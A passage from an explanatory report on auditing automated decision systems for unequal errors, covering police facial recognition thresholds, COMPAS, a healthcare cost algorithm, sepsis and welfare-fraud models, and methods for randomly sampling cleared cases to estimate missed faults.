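The National Physical Laboratory weighted its searches to match police arrests, of which Black women made up 1% and white men 69%. It looked only at searches for people who were not in the database, so every candidate returned was false. Without a threshold, every search returned somebody, and the top candidate was a Black woman 4% of the time. At a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of searches returned anybody, but 9% of the top candidates were Black women. The threshold therefore more than doubled Black women's share of the false candidates, while reducing their number from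 about 4 to about 1 per 100 searches. Whether the threshold made the system fairer depends on whether the share or the number matters more, and for an individual Black woman in the database, the number matters more.

### A stricter threshold, reversed within weeks

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold in response. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents they saw, that the council reversed the change the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

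This is a much steeper fall than the test would suggest for correct matches, since the software still found about 92% of the people in the database at a threshold of 0.90. Most of the lost leads may have been false, or pictures from real investigations may get lower scores than test pictures, so that the stricter threshold also removed many correct matches. The police could not tell which from the number of leads, because they did not know the right answer for each search.

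The test pictures were better than many of those police have to use. They were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can change with picture quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

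The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office summary puts the rate of correct matches at the police's operating setting above 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. In the test, the software achieved this rate only at those thresholds, where the groups' false match rates differed substantially.

When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. The old algorithm also had a setting, 0.85, at which the differences in false matches were not statistically significant, but police were unwilling to use it in 2024. The new algorithm will help only if police are willing to use it at a fairer setting.

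The police reissued their training and guidance on checking matches, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only a week before publication and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

In November 2026, the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. CaraComp adds that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. This high share suggests that police had not gone back to the stricter threshold. Earlier in November, the Home Office had promised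 new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### From the laboratory to an investigation

An investigator cannot work out from even an accurate test how likely a candidate is to be the right person, because that also depends on what share of the people police search for are in the database. For example, with the test's error rates for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, if half of the women searched for are in the database, about 91% of the searches that return a candidate will be for a woman who is in it. If only one in twenty is in the database, the figure drops to 35%.

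The result also applies only to one version of one product. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. Police cannot copy a threshold from one product to another either. Computer Weekly reports that an earlier test by the same laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups with NEC's software at a threshold of 0.6. Cognitec's software produced large differences even at 0.70, but the two products use different scales. NIST stresses that neither kind of score is a probability that two faces match.

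The laboratory tested the software without the people who review its results. The Home Office relies on these reviewers to catch false matches, but the inspectors found that they don't always do so. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that officers relied on matches too heavily in a small number of cases. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. Better training may correct these habits, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on hard cases, so a reviewer may be unable to spot them.

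According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### Chest X-rays wrongly cleared

In medicine, clearing someone who is ill is often the more dangerous error. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues studied models that read chest X-rays and can report "no finding", meaning no sign of disease (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). They used three large collections of X-rays, separately and combined, and counted how often the models reported "no finding" for patients whose records showed a disease. A patient missed this way may wait longer for treatment.

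This error is a false negative in this report's terms, because the model clears a patient who has the feature it should detect. The researchers call it a false positive, because they treat "no finding" as the positive result. The error was more common in groups that American medicine has tended to serve badly, such as Black patients and patients with public insurance for low-income people. It was even more common among patients in two such groups, such as Hispanic women.

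Nobody re-examined these patients to establish the true answers. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, so a label could be wrong if the radiologist missed something or the software misread the report. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker made this a central objection in a 2022 reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. The test X-rays came from the same collections as the training X-rays, so any bias in the labels would affect both.

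Wrong labels can produce a gap in error rates between groups even when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the patients labelled as ill in one group are actually healthy, compared with 2% in another. A perfect model would clear these patients, and the evaluator would record false negative rates of 10% and 2%. Wrong labels can also hide a real gap. If radiologists often overlook a disease in one group and a model repeats their mistakes, the evaluator will count those mistakes as correct answers.

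Later work found similar gaps in newer models that learn from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports a difference of around 20 percentage points in the rate of wrongful "no finding" results between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. A single threshold can produce this pattern, as it did in towns X and Y, so the gap alone does not show that the models read some patients' X-rays less well. The paper measured the gaps on one of the collections from the 2021 study, so the doubt about the labels remains.

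## Studies of deployed systems' records

Records from a live system cover the people it judged rather than test cases chosen by evaluators, but they may include true outcomes for only some of those people. Researchers therefore have to check whose outcomes are available, which differs across four well-known systems: a risk score for criminal defendants, an algorithm that picks patients for extra care, a hospital warning system for sepsis, and a Dutch city's welfare fraud model.

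| System | True answer | Whose answer the researchers could see |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk score | A new arrest within two years | Flagged and cleared defendants, but only while they were free |
| Care programme algorithm | Illness in health records | All patients, selected or not |
| Epic sepsis model | Signs of sepsis in hospital records | Patients with and without alerts, but usually only if doctors treated an infection |
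| Rotterdam fraud model | A breach found by an investigator | Nobody's |

### COMPAS and the people who could reoffend

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to hold defendants before trial. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and searched public records for later arrests. A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a flag. After they removed people with too little follow-up, 7,214 defendants remained, including these:

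| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, nearly half of the white defendants and 28% of the Black defendants had a low score.

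Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and is now called Equivant, analysed ProPublica's data and rejected the charge of bias. Its defence, set out in *Response to ProPublica*, relied partly on precision, which was similar for both races. The two positions are compatible because groups with different base rates generally can't have both equal precision and equal error rates.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. The reporters meant to keep only people they could follow for two years, which ruled out anyone scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they had applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, so the data included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Without them, the share of defendants who reoffended within two years falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates, and the racial gap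 between them, stay the same because they count only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate hardly changes, since the extra reoffenders had been flagged about as often as the others. But precision across all defendants falls from 61% to about 52% if the false negative rate is unchanged.

ProPublica could calculate both error rates because the county released most defendants at some point, whatever their score. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the same records to follow 8,690 defendants from their first release. Police rearrested 2,410 of them for a new offence. For the other 6,280, observation ended when they returned to custody for another reason or when the data ended.

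But the records cannot show what defendants would have done during their time in jail, and the score influenced who stayed there. ProPublica therefore left time in custody out of the two-year follow-up period. As a result, people who spent much of that period in custody and did not reoffend dropped out of the sample, while those who reoffended soon after release stayed in.

The records also show arrests rather than offences, so reoffenders who escape arrest count as people who did not reoffend. If police catch a smaller share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, the true precision for white defendants would be higher than the measured figure, and the similar precision on which Northpointe relied could hide a real difference. Arrest records alone cannot show whether this happened.

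### The hit-rate test

Northpointe's defence is a form of hit-rate test, or outcome test, which compares precision across groups. The reasoning is that if investigators find less wrongdoing among the people they flag in one group, they must be flagging that group on weaker evidence. The test is attractive because it needs outcomes only for flagged cases. DWP's fairness assessment uses the same idea.

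By this test, COMPAS treated Black and white defendants almost alike but treated men and women differently. Among defendants with a high score, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate assessment for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The test can fail because precision averages over all flagged cases, including those far above the threshold (the problem of infra-marginality). Suppose an office investigates every claim with at least a 30% risk of being faulty. In the north, it flags 100 claims with a 30% risk and 100 with an 80% risk, and finds that 55% are faulty. In the south, it flags 180 claims with a 30% risk and 20 with an 80% risk, and finds that 35% are faulty. By this test, the office appears to be too hard on the south, although it applies the same standard everywhere.

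The office could remove the gap by clearing 160 of the southern claims with a 30% risk. In both regions, 55% of flagged claims would then be faulty, but the office would be treating the south more leniently, so equal hit rates do not prove equal treatment.

Comparing people with the same score avoids this problem, but it still relies on the recorded outcome being the right one.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

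Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, based on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. Because flagged patients could get extra help, the more harmful error was to clear someone who was seriously ill.

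The hospital had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings for patients whether or not the algorithm had selected them, so the researchers could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Infra-marginality cannot explain these differences, because the patients had the same scores.

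The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race, and treated cost as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute to the difference in cost.

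An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. They argue that auditors should ask who chose a system's target and why, as well as whether its error rates differ between groups.

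To estimate how many Black patients the hospital was passing over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu present this rise as the effect of replacing cost with a better measure of need. The researchers tested that change separately by training three new models, and the rise was smaller. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

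| What the model predicts | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ only modestly in how well they find expensive or ill patients, but the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

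Doctors corrected little of the bias. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

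Health records list only the conditions that doctors diagnosed, and people with poorer access to care probably have more undiagnosed ones. If so, the study understates how much sicker the Black patients were.

### Counting missed cases of sepsis

Epic Systems, a large hospital records software company, sells a model that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they examined 38,455 hospital stays and found sepsis in 2,552. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, which suggests that only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

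The number of missed cases depends on what counts as sepsis. The researchers used criteria from American public health and Medicare authorities, while Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

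Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The researchers set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases, which fixed the share it missed at 40% in advance. At these thresholds, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

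The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before one was available. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Where 30% were excluded, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

The definition of sepsis hides other misses, because a patient counted as a case only if they had both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both overlooked a patient's sepsis, the patient would count as a true negative. Alerts can also affect which patients count as cases, because they may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind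 less likely.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) hid a new model's scores from clinicians so that alerts would not influence the results. They ran the model for more than five months at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Among 198,494 visits, they found 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases of sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition with the most cases, and with a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases and missed about 1,000. About 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

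Under the same definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all visits, but more than two thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75.

Both 2026 studies compared demographic groups mainly by AUC. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. But two groups with the same AUC can have different false negative rates at the same threshold.

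### How Rotterdam's model got its training cases

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city selected about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people for investigation each year. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists later obtained the model and its code. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the source code of some charts. The data did not include the results of the investigations.

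The model's training data covered people the city had already investigated. The city had chosen some of them at random and others through themed checks, such as a check of all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. It had investigated others because of anonymous tips or because the model had selected them, and it added the cases the model had selected when it retrained the model each year. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, about half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, whether deliberately or by mistake, compared with about 21% of a random sample.

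This mixture could mislead the model even if every investigation reached the right answer. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but most women in the data were investigated because of tips, half of which are correct, and most men through themed checks, which find a breach in one case out of five. The model would wrongly learn that women are more likely to break the rules.

The training data also contained very few young people. Recipients under 27 made up about 7% of the welfare population, so a representative data set of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Yet age affected the score more than any other characteristic, and younger people received higher scores.

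To see how the model used each characteristic, the journalists changed it for everyone in the data and compared the scores. The model flagged 1.25 times as many people when they recorded everyone as a woman as when they recorded everyone as a man. It flagged 2.2 times as many when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. It was more than five times as likely to flag a profile combining several characteristics of a migrant mother as one with the opposite characteristics.

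These experiments show what raised a person's score, but the journalists could not calculate error rates or precision for any group because they lacked the investigation results. They also did not know which people the city had chosen at random, the only group that could have fairly represented all recipients.

The city did have data on outcomes, and its internal evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. In the random sample, 21% of people had broken the rules. If "50% more accurate" means that the rate among flagged people was 1.5 times as high, more than two thirds of them had done nothing wrong. The city's code included a test for whether some groups were overrepresented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city suspended the model in 2021 after similar assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

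### Why appeals give a distorted picture

An organisation could instead look for errors in its complaints, appeals and overturned decisions. One successful appeal can reveal a fault that affected thousands of other people. But these records cannot give an error rate, because many wrongful flags never lead to an appeal. Someone wrongly flagged has to learn about the decision, realise that it is wrong and know how to challenge it. They also need time and sometimes money, and Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that automation can shift the burden of appealing onto applicants, patients and welfare recipients. They must then convince a reviewer, who may be relying on the same incorrect file.

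If these obstacles differ between groups, appeal records can mislead readers about which group has more wrongful flags. The invented benefits office wrongly flagged 855 people in group A and 950 in group B. Suppose it refused all their claims, 40% of those in group A and 10% of those in group B appealed, and every appeal succeeded. The office would overturn 342 decisions in group A and 95 in group B. Group A would account for 78% of the overturned decisions, although it had fewer than half of the wrongful flags.

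Some wrongful flags lead to investigations that harm people but end without a penalty, leaving no decision to appeal. Lighthouse Reports interviewed Imane, a mother of two whom Rotterdam had investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. She described how the investigations had harmed her mental and physical health.

Wrongful clearances almost never appear in appeals. The invented office cleared 1,150 faulty claims, and the people who filed them have no reason to complain. When a system decides who gets help, people it wrongly clears as not needing it do have a reason to complain, but they may not know that it made a decision about them. To challenge the care programme algorithm, a patient would have had to know that it existed and that it had ranked healthier people higher.

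Tips from the public, such as those Rotterdam received, can reveal some wrongful clearances. But they depend on whom other people watch and suspect, so they are not a representative sample either.

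## How to draw and use a random sample of cleared cases

Rotterdam investigated some welfare recipients at random, but the journalists who obtained its data could not tell which ones, so they could not use those investigations to estimate anything. Counter-sampling works only if the organisation plans the draw, records it and completes the checks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define which cases count as cleared, over what period, and what counts as a fault.
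2. Give every cleared case a known chance of selection above zero, and record these chances before the draw.
3. Raise the chances for small groups and, within limits, for cases with scores just below the threshold.
4. Hide the system's verdict from the people who review the cases.
5. Review flagged and cleared cases to the same standard, and finish every case drawn.
6. Weight each result by one divided by the case's chance of selection.

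The first step is easy to get wrong. If the benefits office draws its sample from a list that omits automatically paid claims, the results don't cover those claims. If the office replaced its model in June, a sample from the whole year mixes claims handled by two different systems. Claims that the system flagged and an employee then approved don't belong on the list, because somebody has already examined them. The office can sample those claims separately to check its employees' decisions.

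### Why small groups need larger shares

If the office draws 1,000 claims at random from the 94,345 it cleared, only about 93 will come from group B, and on average fewer than three of those will be faulty. The sample has a 7% chance of containing no faulty claims from group B. If it contains three, the false negative rate for group B could be anywhere from 19% to 76%.

The office can avoid this by drawing 1,000 claims from each group. A cleared claim from group B then has an 11.4% chance of selection, compared with 1.2% for one from group A. For each group, the calculation is:

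missed claims = cleared claims × (faulty claims in sample ÷ claims sampled)

false negative rate = missed claims ÷ (caught claims + missed claims)

The office already knows how many faulty claims it caught, because it investigated every flagged claim. If the samples contain the average number of faulty claims, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cleared claims | 85,545 | 8,800 |
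| Claims sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sampling weight | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Faulty claims in sample (average) | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Estimated missed claims | 900 | 250 |
| Faulty claims caught | 3,600 | 250 |
| Estimated false negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| 95% range for missed claims | 359 to 1,441 | 159 to 341 |
| 95% range for false negative rate | 9% to 29% | 39% to 58% |

The ranges come from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from one random sample to another. If *N* is the number of cleared claims in the group, *n* the number sampled and *p* the share of the sample that is faulty, the standard error of the number of missed claims is:

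*N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

For group B, the standard error is 8,800 × √(0.0284 × 0.9716 ÷ 1,000), or about 46 claims. The range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 91 claims, on each side of 250. Multiplying the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*) accounts for the office having checked a sizeable part of the group, and narrows group B's range to between 40% and 57%.

Both ranges are wide, but they do not overlap. The estimated gap between the groups is 30 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 17 to 43. The office can be confident that it misses a larger share of faulty claims in group B, which it could not have learned from its own records. It would need 2,000 checks on top of its 5,655 investigations, an increase of 35%.

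The formula is only approximate when a sample contains few faults. If the sample from group A contained 11 faults, an exact calculation would put the false negative rate between 12% and 32%, while the formula gives 10% to 29%. Dividing one estimate by another also introduces bias. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this bias for recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. On average, the estimated false negative rate for group B would be too low by less than half a percentage point with 1,000 claims, and by about five points with 93.

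### Weighting the results

The two samples together contain about 39 faulty claims out of 2,000, or 1.9%. Applying that share to all cleared claims would give an estimate of about 1,836 missed faulty claims, but the true number is 1,150. The estimate is wrong because group B makes up half of the combined sample but less than a tenth of cleared claims. Weighting corrects this by counting each faulty claim in the sample as 85.5 claims if it is from group A and 8.8 if it is from group B, which gives 900 + 250 = 1,150.

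The Horvitz–Thompson estimator accounts for differences in cases' chances of selection. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) explains that unequal chances do not prevent a valid estimate as long as the analyst knows and uses them. If staff swap a difficult case for an easier one, the recorded chances are no longer correct.

The office must also fix the sample size in advance. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that testing repeatedly until a sample looks good enough biases the result.

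### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed faults are often more common just below the threshold, so checking more claims there can make the estimate more precise. Suppose 100 of the 250 missed claims in group B are among the 1,000 cleared claims with the highest scores. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each score band is proportional to *N*√[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *N* is the number of cleared claims in the band and *p* is the proportion of them that were missed. With 1,000 checks in total, 219 go to the top band and 781 to the other 7,800 claims. This is about as precise as 1,140 checks spread evenly.

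Concentrating the checks much more heavily in the top band would be a mistake. If the office made 900 checks in the top band and only 100 elsewhere, those 100 would contain about two faulty claims, each counted as 78 in the estimate. The margin of error would be more than twice as large as with an evenly spread sample.

An office does not know in advance where its missed faults are. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested a method that uses a pilot sample to decide which cases to check. A model scores the cleared cases and divides them into bands of equal size. Reviewers check a small pilot sample from each band, and the results determine where the remaining checks go. The calculation adds one imaginary faulty case and one imaginary sound case to each band, so that a band is not excluded just because its pilot sample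 contained no faults.

In a simulation with online comments, the best version of this method needed up to half as many checks as simple random sampling, while the worst versions did not reduce the number. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimates, because people decide which cases are faulty and the weights account for how the cases were selected.

### Reviewing the sample

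A reviewer who knows that the system cleared a case may look less hard for a fault. If the office put its 2,000 sampled claims in a separate queue, reviewers would soon learn that 98% of them are sound. If it instead mixed them with the 5,655 flagged claims and removed the scores and reasons for flagging, about half the claims in the queue would be faulty. DWP likewise hides risk ratings from the employees who decide requests for advances.

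Some medical studies hide the system's result too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out.

Hiding the system's verdict makes an investigation harder when the reason for a flag would help the investigator. One solution is to have the investigator record a first conclusion before seeing the reason, and to use only that conclusion when calculating error rates.

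Cleared and flagged cases also need the same depth of review. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that random research audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) go through a tax return almost line by line, while the agency's ordinary audits concentrate on specific issues. If the benefits office did the same, it would find faults in cleared claims that it would have missed in flagged ones. Its false negative rate would then look too high, because it would be counting missed claims more thoroughly than caught ones.

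Unfinished cases also make the estimate less certain. If 100 of the 1,000 people drawn from group B do not respond, the office should report two estimates of the false negative rate, one counting all 100 claims as sound and the other counting them all as faulty. With 26 faults among the other 900, these estimates would be 48% and 82%. Following up the people who did not respond may therefore improve the estimate more than drawing a larger sample.

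### A sample with no faults

A system may have missed faults even if a sample of its cleared cases contains none. If a share *p* of cleared cases is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all sound is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If *n* random checks find no faults, an organisation can say with 95% confidence that the faulty share is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*.

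If the 93 claims from group B in the first sample were all sound, up to 3.2% of the group's cleared claims could still be faulty, or about 284 claims. The office caught 250, so the false negative rate could be as high as 53%. If 1,000 checks in group B found no faulty claims, the limit would be 0.3%, or about 26 missed claims, and the false negative rate would be below 10%.

The same reasoning gives a sample size. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for checking stored answers to database queries, uses a formula for this. If 299 checks find no faults, an organisation can be 95% confident that at most 1% of cases are faulty, however many cases there are. But 1% would mean 88 missed claims in group B and 855 in group A, so the organisation should convert the limit into a number of missed cases before deciding whether it is low enough.

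### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers run elusion tests on search software to measure the share of set-aside documents that are relevant. This share, called the elusion rate, is the same as the false omission rate. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes a test that the agreed procedure required in a US antitrust case. It treats a low elusion rate as a sign that the software found most of the relevant documents.

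Judging a search by its elusion rate, the share of unread documents that are relevant, can badly mislead when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a search finds 5,000 relevant documents and leaves 950,000 unread. An elusion rate of 1% would mean that 9,500 relevant documents remain and the search found only about a third of the total. Lawyers need to compare the number missed with the number found.

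An overall figure can also hide a failure with one type of document. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, give an example with 800 relevant reports and 200 relevant emails. The software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails, so it finds 75% of the relevant documents overall but only 25% of the relevant emails.

This problem arose in a dispute between Epic Games and Apple. Epic said that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic argued that counting them could let Apple report finding more than 75% of relevant documents when it had found only 57% of the relevant documents that weren't versions of that email. Guha and colleagues recommend measuring results separately for each type of document, using a stratified random sample of the documents nobody has read yet. They acknowledge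 that this may be impossible for very small categories.

In criminal cases, a document can matter because it contradicts what the searchers are looking for. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence. In *AI Suppression*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated software that learns from the documents reviewers mark as relevant and suggests similar ones. The search ends after several rounds produce nothing new.

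When reviewers marked only incriminating documents, the search missed the evidence that favoured the defence. Marking both kinds worked when the software could easily separate them from irrelevant documents. But if favourable documents were rare, a combined search could find all the incriminating ones and stop before finding any favourable ones. A separate search for favourable documents found them soon after the first one turned up by chance.

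Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend two searches. Their simulations used invented data with only two characteristics per document, so they show that this failure can happen but not how often. An elusion test could detect the failure only if reviewers looked for both kinds of evidence and the sample was large enough. If 20 favourable documents remained among a million, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 6% chance of including at least one.

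### Prevalence sampling on social media

Social media companies remove posts that break their rules and leave the rest visible, so visible posts are the cleared cases. In prevalence sampling, a company draws a random sample of what people see and has reviewers count the violations. Wei and colleagues report that Facebook does this and publishes the results, for example that 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech.

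To judge how well its moderation works, the company can multiply the prevalence by the number of visible posts to estimate how many violations it missed, then compare this with the number it correctly removed. Prevalence alone is not enough, because it also depends on how many violating posts people write. Wei and colleagues argue that companies should report this comparison under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy.

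Accuracy alone would be a poor indicator, as it is for other rare faults. In one simulation, a simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones.

The difficulty is that violations are rare. The table gives the number of randomly chosen posts that reviewers would have to check for the estimated prevalence to be within 20% or 10% of the true figure, with 95% probability:

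| True prevalence | Checks needed to be within 20% | Checks needed to be within 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many checks. To estimate its missed claims to within 20%, the benefits office would need about 2,400 checks in group B and 8,200 in group A, far more than the 2,000 that revealed the gap between the two groups.

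Wei and colleagues also applied their method to six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks among comments from December 2022. Using eight score bands and 50 pilot comments from each, they calculated that their method would need 15% to 42% fewer checks than simple random sampling. In the politics community, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 10% of all attacks. In the legal advice community, the figures were 1.5% and 84%. These removal rates are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed all were attacks.

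The result also depends on whether the company samples posts or views. A post that a million people saw counts once in a sample of posts and a million times in a sample of views. A company could miss few posts but many views if the posts it missed were popular.

### Waiting for missed cases to appear

Some missed cases are discovered later. In breast cancer screening, doctors count interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Counting them avoids giving random biopsies to women whose mammograms look normal.

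Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used this measure in a trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Half received standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram and helped them look for cancer:

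| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| 95% range for sensitivity | 76.4% to 84.2% | 68.9% to 78.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

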